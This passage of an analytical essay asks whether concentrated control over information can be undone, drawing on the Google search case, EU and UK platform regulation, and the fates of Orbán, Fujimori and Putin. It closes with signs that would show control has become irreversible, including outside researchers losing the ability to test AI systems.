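These defeats rest partly on evidence that new competitors can succeed, which makes them less discouraging. TikTok took users' time from Facebook, and Gemini and Claude grew. But this also means that competition and legal action are not independent ways of undoing control. In the search case, the judge refused to ban the payments partly because he expected competition from AI to limit Google's power. If he was wrong, both competition and the law will have failed to limit it. Google's measured share of search was slightly higher in October 2026 than its 2025 average, although that measure does not count people who ask a chatbot instead of searching.

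European regulators can restrict large platforms without first proving an illegal monopoly. Since March 2024 the EU's Digital Markets Act has barred the largest platforms, called "gatekeepers", from certain practices, such as ranking their own services above those of competitors. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Act. In October 2025 Britain's competition authority gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which lets the authority set rules for how the company behaves. In January 2026 the authority proposed letting publishers keep their articles out of Google's AI summaries without disappearing from its ordinary results.

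That proposal would remove one source of Google's power over publishers. But most of these measures, like ordinary competition law, protect other businesses rather than the losing side of a political debate.

### Voting out a government that controls the news

Hungary's government captured most of the country's news media and still lost power. After Viktor Orbán returned as prime minister in 2010, his government turned public broadcasting into its mouthpiece and gave state advertising to friendly outlets. Allied businessmen bought newspapers, radio stations and websites, and in 2018 they donated more than 400 outlets to one foundation. Orbán's party, Fidesz, won elections in 2014, 2018 and 2022. In April 2026 it lost to Tisza, a party led by the former Fidesz insider Péter Magyar, which won more than two-thirds of the seats in parliament.

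Several things can explain the result, though it is hard to say how much each mattered. The economy had stagnated after a period of very high inflation, which voters could notice whatever the news reported. In 2024 the independent website 444 revealed that the president had pardoned a man convicted of helping to cover up child sexual abuse. She resigned, and Magyar broke publicly with the government. He then toured small towns that relied heavily on pro-government media and built a large following on Facebook. The electoral system, which Fidesz had designed to reward the largest party, magnified his victory.

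The election is good evidence that voters can remove a government even when it controls most news outlets. It is weaker evidence about technology firms, because Orbán never controlled Facebook or YouTube, which Magyar used to get around the captured media. If Meta had quietly hidden his posts, he would have lost one of his main ways of reaching voters. Large foreign platforms can therefore protect a country against its own government, as long as they do not side with that government.

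A news source that holds proof of a crime can matter far more than its audience suggests, although in Prat's models a source with a tiny attention share has almost no power. In Peru during the 1990s, Vladimiro Montesinos, the intelligence chief under President Alberto Fujimori, bribed the owners of most of the main television channels but did not bribe Canal N, a cable channel with few subscribers. In September 2000 Canal N broadcast a video of Montesinos paying an opposition congressman to change sides. Other channels then showed it too, and Fujimori was out of office by the end of November.

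Russia is the main counterexample. In 2001 the state-controlled gas company Gazprom took over NTV, the most important independent television channel, and Vladimir Putin has remained in charge ever since. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the government also blocked Facebook and Instagram, closing the kind of gap in media control that Magyar used in Hungary. Control of the news is only part of the reason Putin's government has outlasted Orbán's, because it also jails opponents and rigs elections.

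The Soviet government controlled the press for much longer than a quarter of a century and still fell. But none of these cases tests the argument that advanced AI could make such control permanent.

### What irreversible control would look like

The length of time that a company stays on top is poor evidence of permanence. Google has led search throughout the sixteen years that MPG One's figures cover. Suppose there had been a 5% chance each year that a rival would displace it. The chance of sixteen years without a change would then be

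0.95^16 ≈ 0.44, or 44%.

If Google had a 1% chance of losing its lead each year, the probability of it keeping the lead this long would be 85%. Its record would therefore be unsurprising whether the lead were permanent or likely to end within a few decades. The record is evidence only against the idea that search engines are easy to displace, because with a 20% yearly chance of losing the lead, a run this long would happen less than 3% of the time.

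It is more informative to look at what happens when people try to end a company's or government's control. The following would be evidence that they no longer could:

1. **Rivals.** A clearly better or cheaper service is available to everyone, no payments or defaults stand in its way, and it still attracts almost no users for many years.
2. **Users.** Journalists prove that a gatekeeper has hidden something important, the story spreads widely, and neither the users nor the company change their behaviour.
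3. **Courts.** A company openly ignores a final judgment, and no government is able or willing to enforce it.
4. **Voters.** Governments that control the news stop losing elections, even where economic conditions are bad and people can still use foreign platforms.
5. **Outside checks.** Researchers can no longer test the systems the public uses, and models that anyone can download fall too far behind to serve as a substitute.

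One of these failures alone would not be enough for an existential catastrophe. Russian voters, for example, cannot currently remove their government, but people elsewhere can still report on it, and it could fall for other reasons. The failures would have to occur together and spread to countries whose governments and companies are now rivals.

The appeal in the Google case could partly test whether concentrated control can be undone. If the court bans payments for default placement and Google's share of search falls, its position will have depended on payments that the law can ban. If its share stays near 90%, the result will be harder to interpret, because people may prefer Google. It would suggest that Google's hold is unbreakable only if a rival that users rated better in blind comparisons also failed to grow.

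Most of these signs would appear late, after people had tried and failed to regain control. If Hadshar is right that epistemic interference has an early point of no return, waiting for them would be a mistake. The loss of outside checks could come earlier, and it is fairly easy to observe. People can tell when a company stops publishing an assistant's instructions or bars researchers from testing it, even though they then lose sight of what the company is doing.
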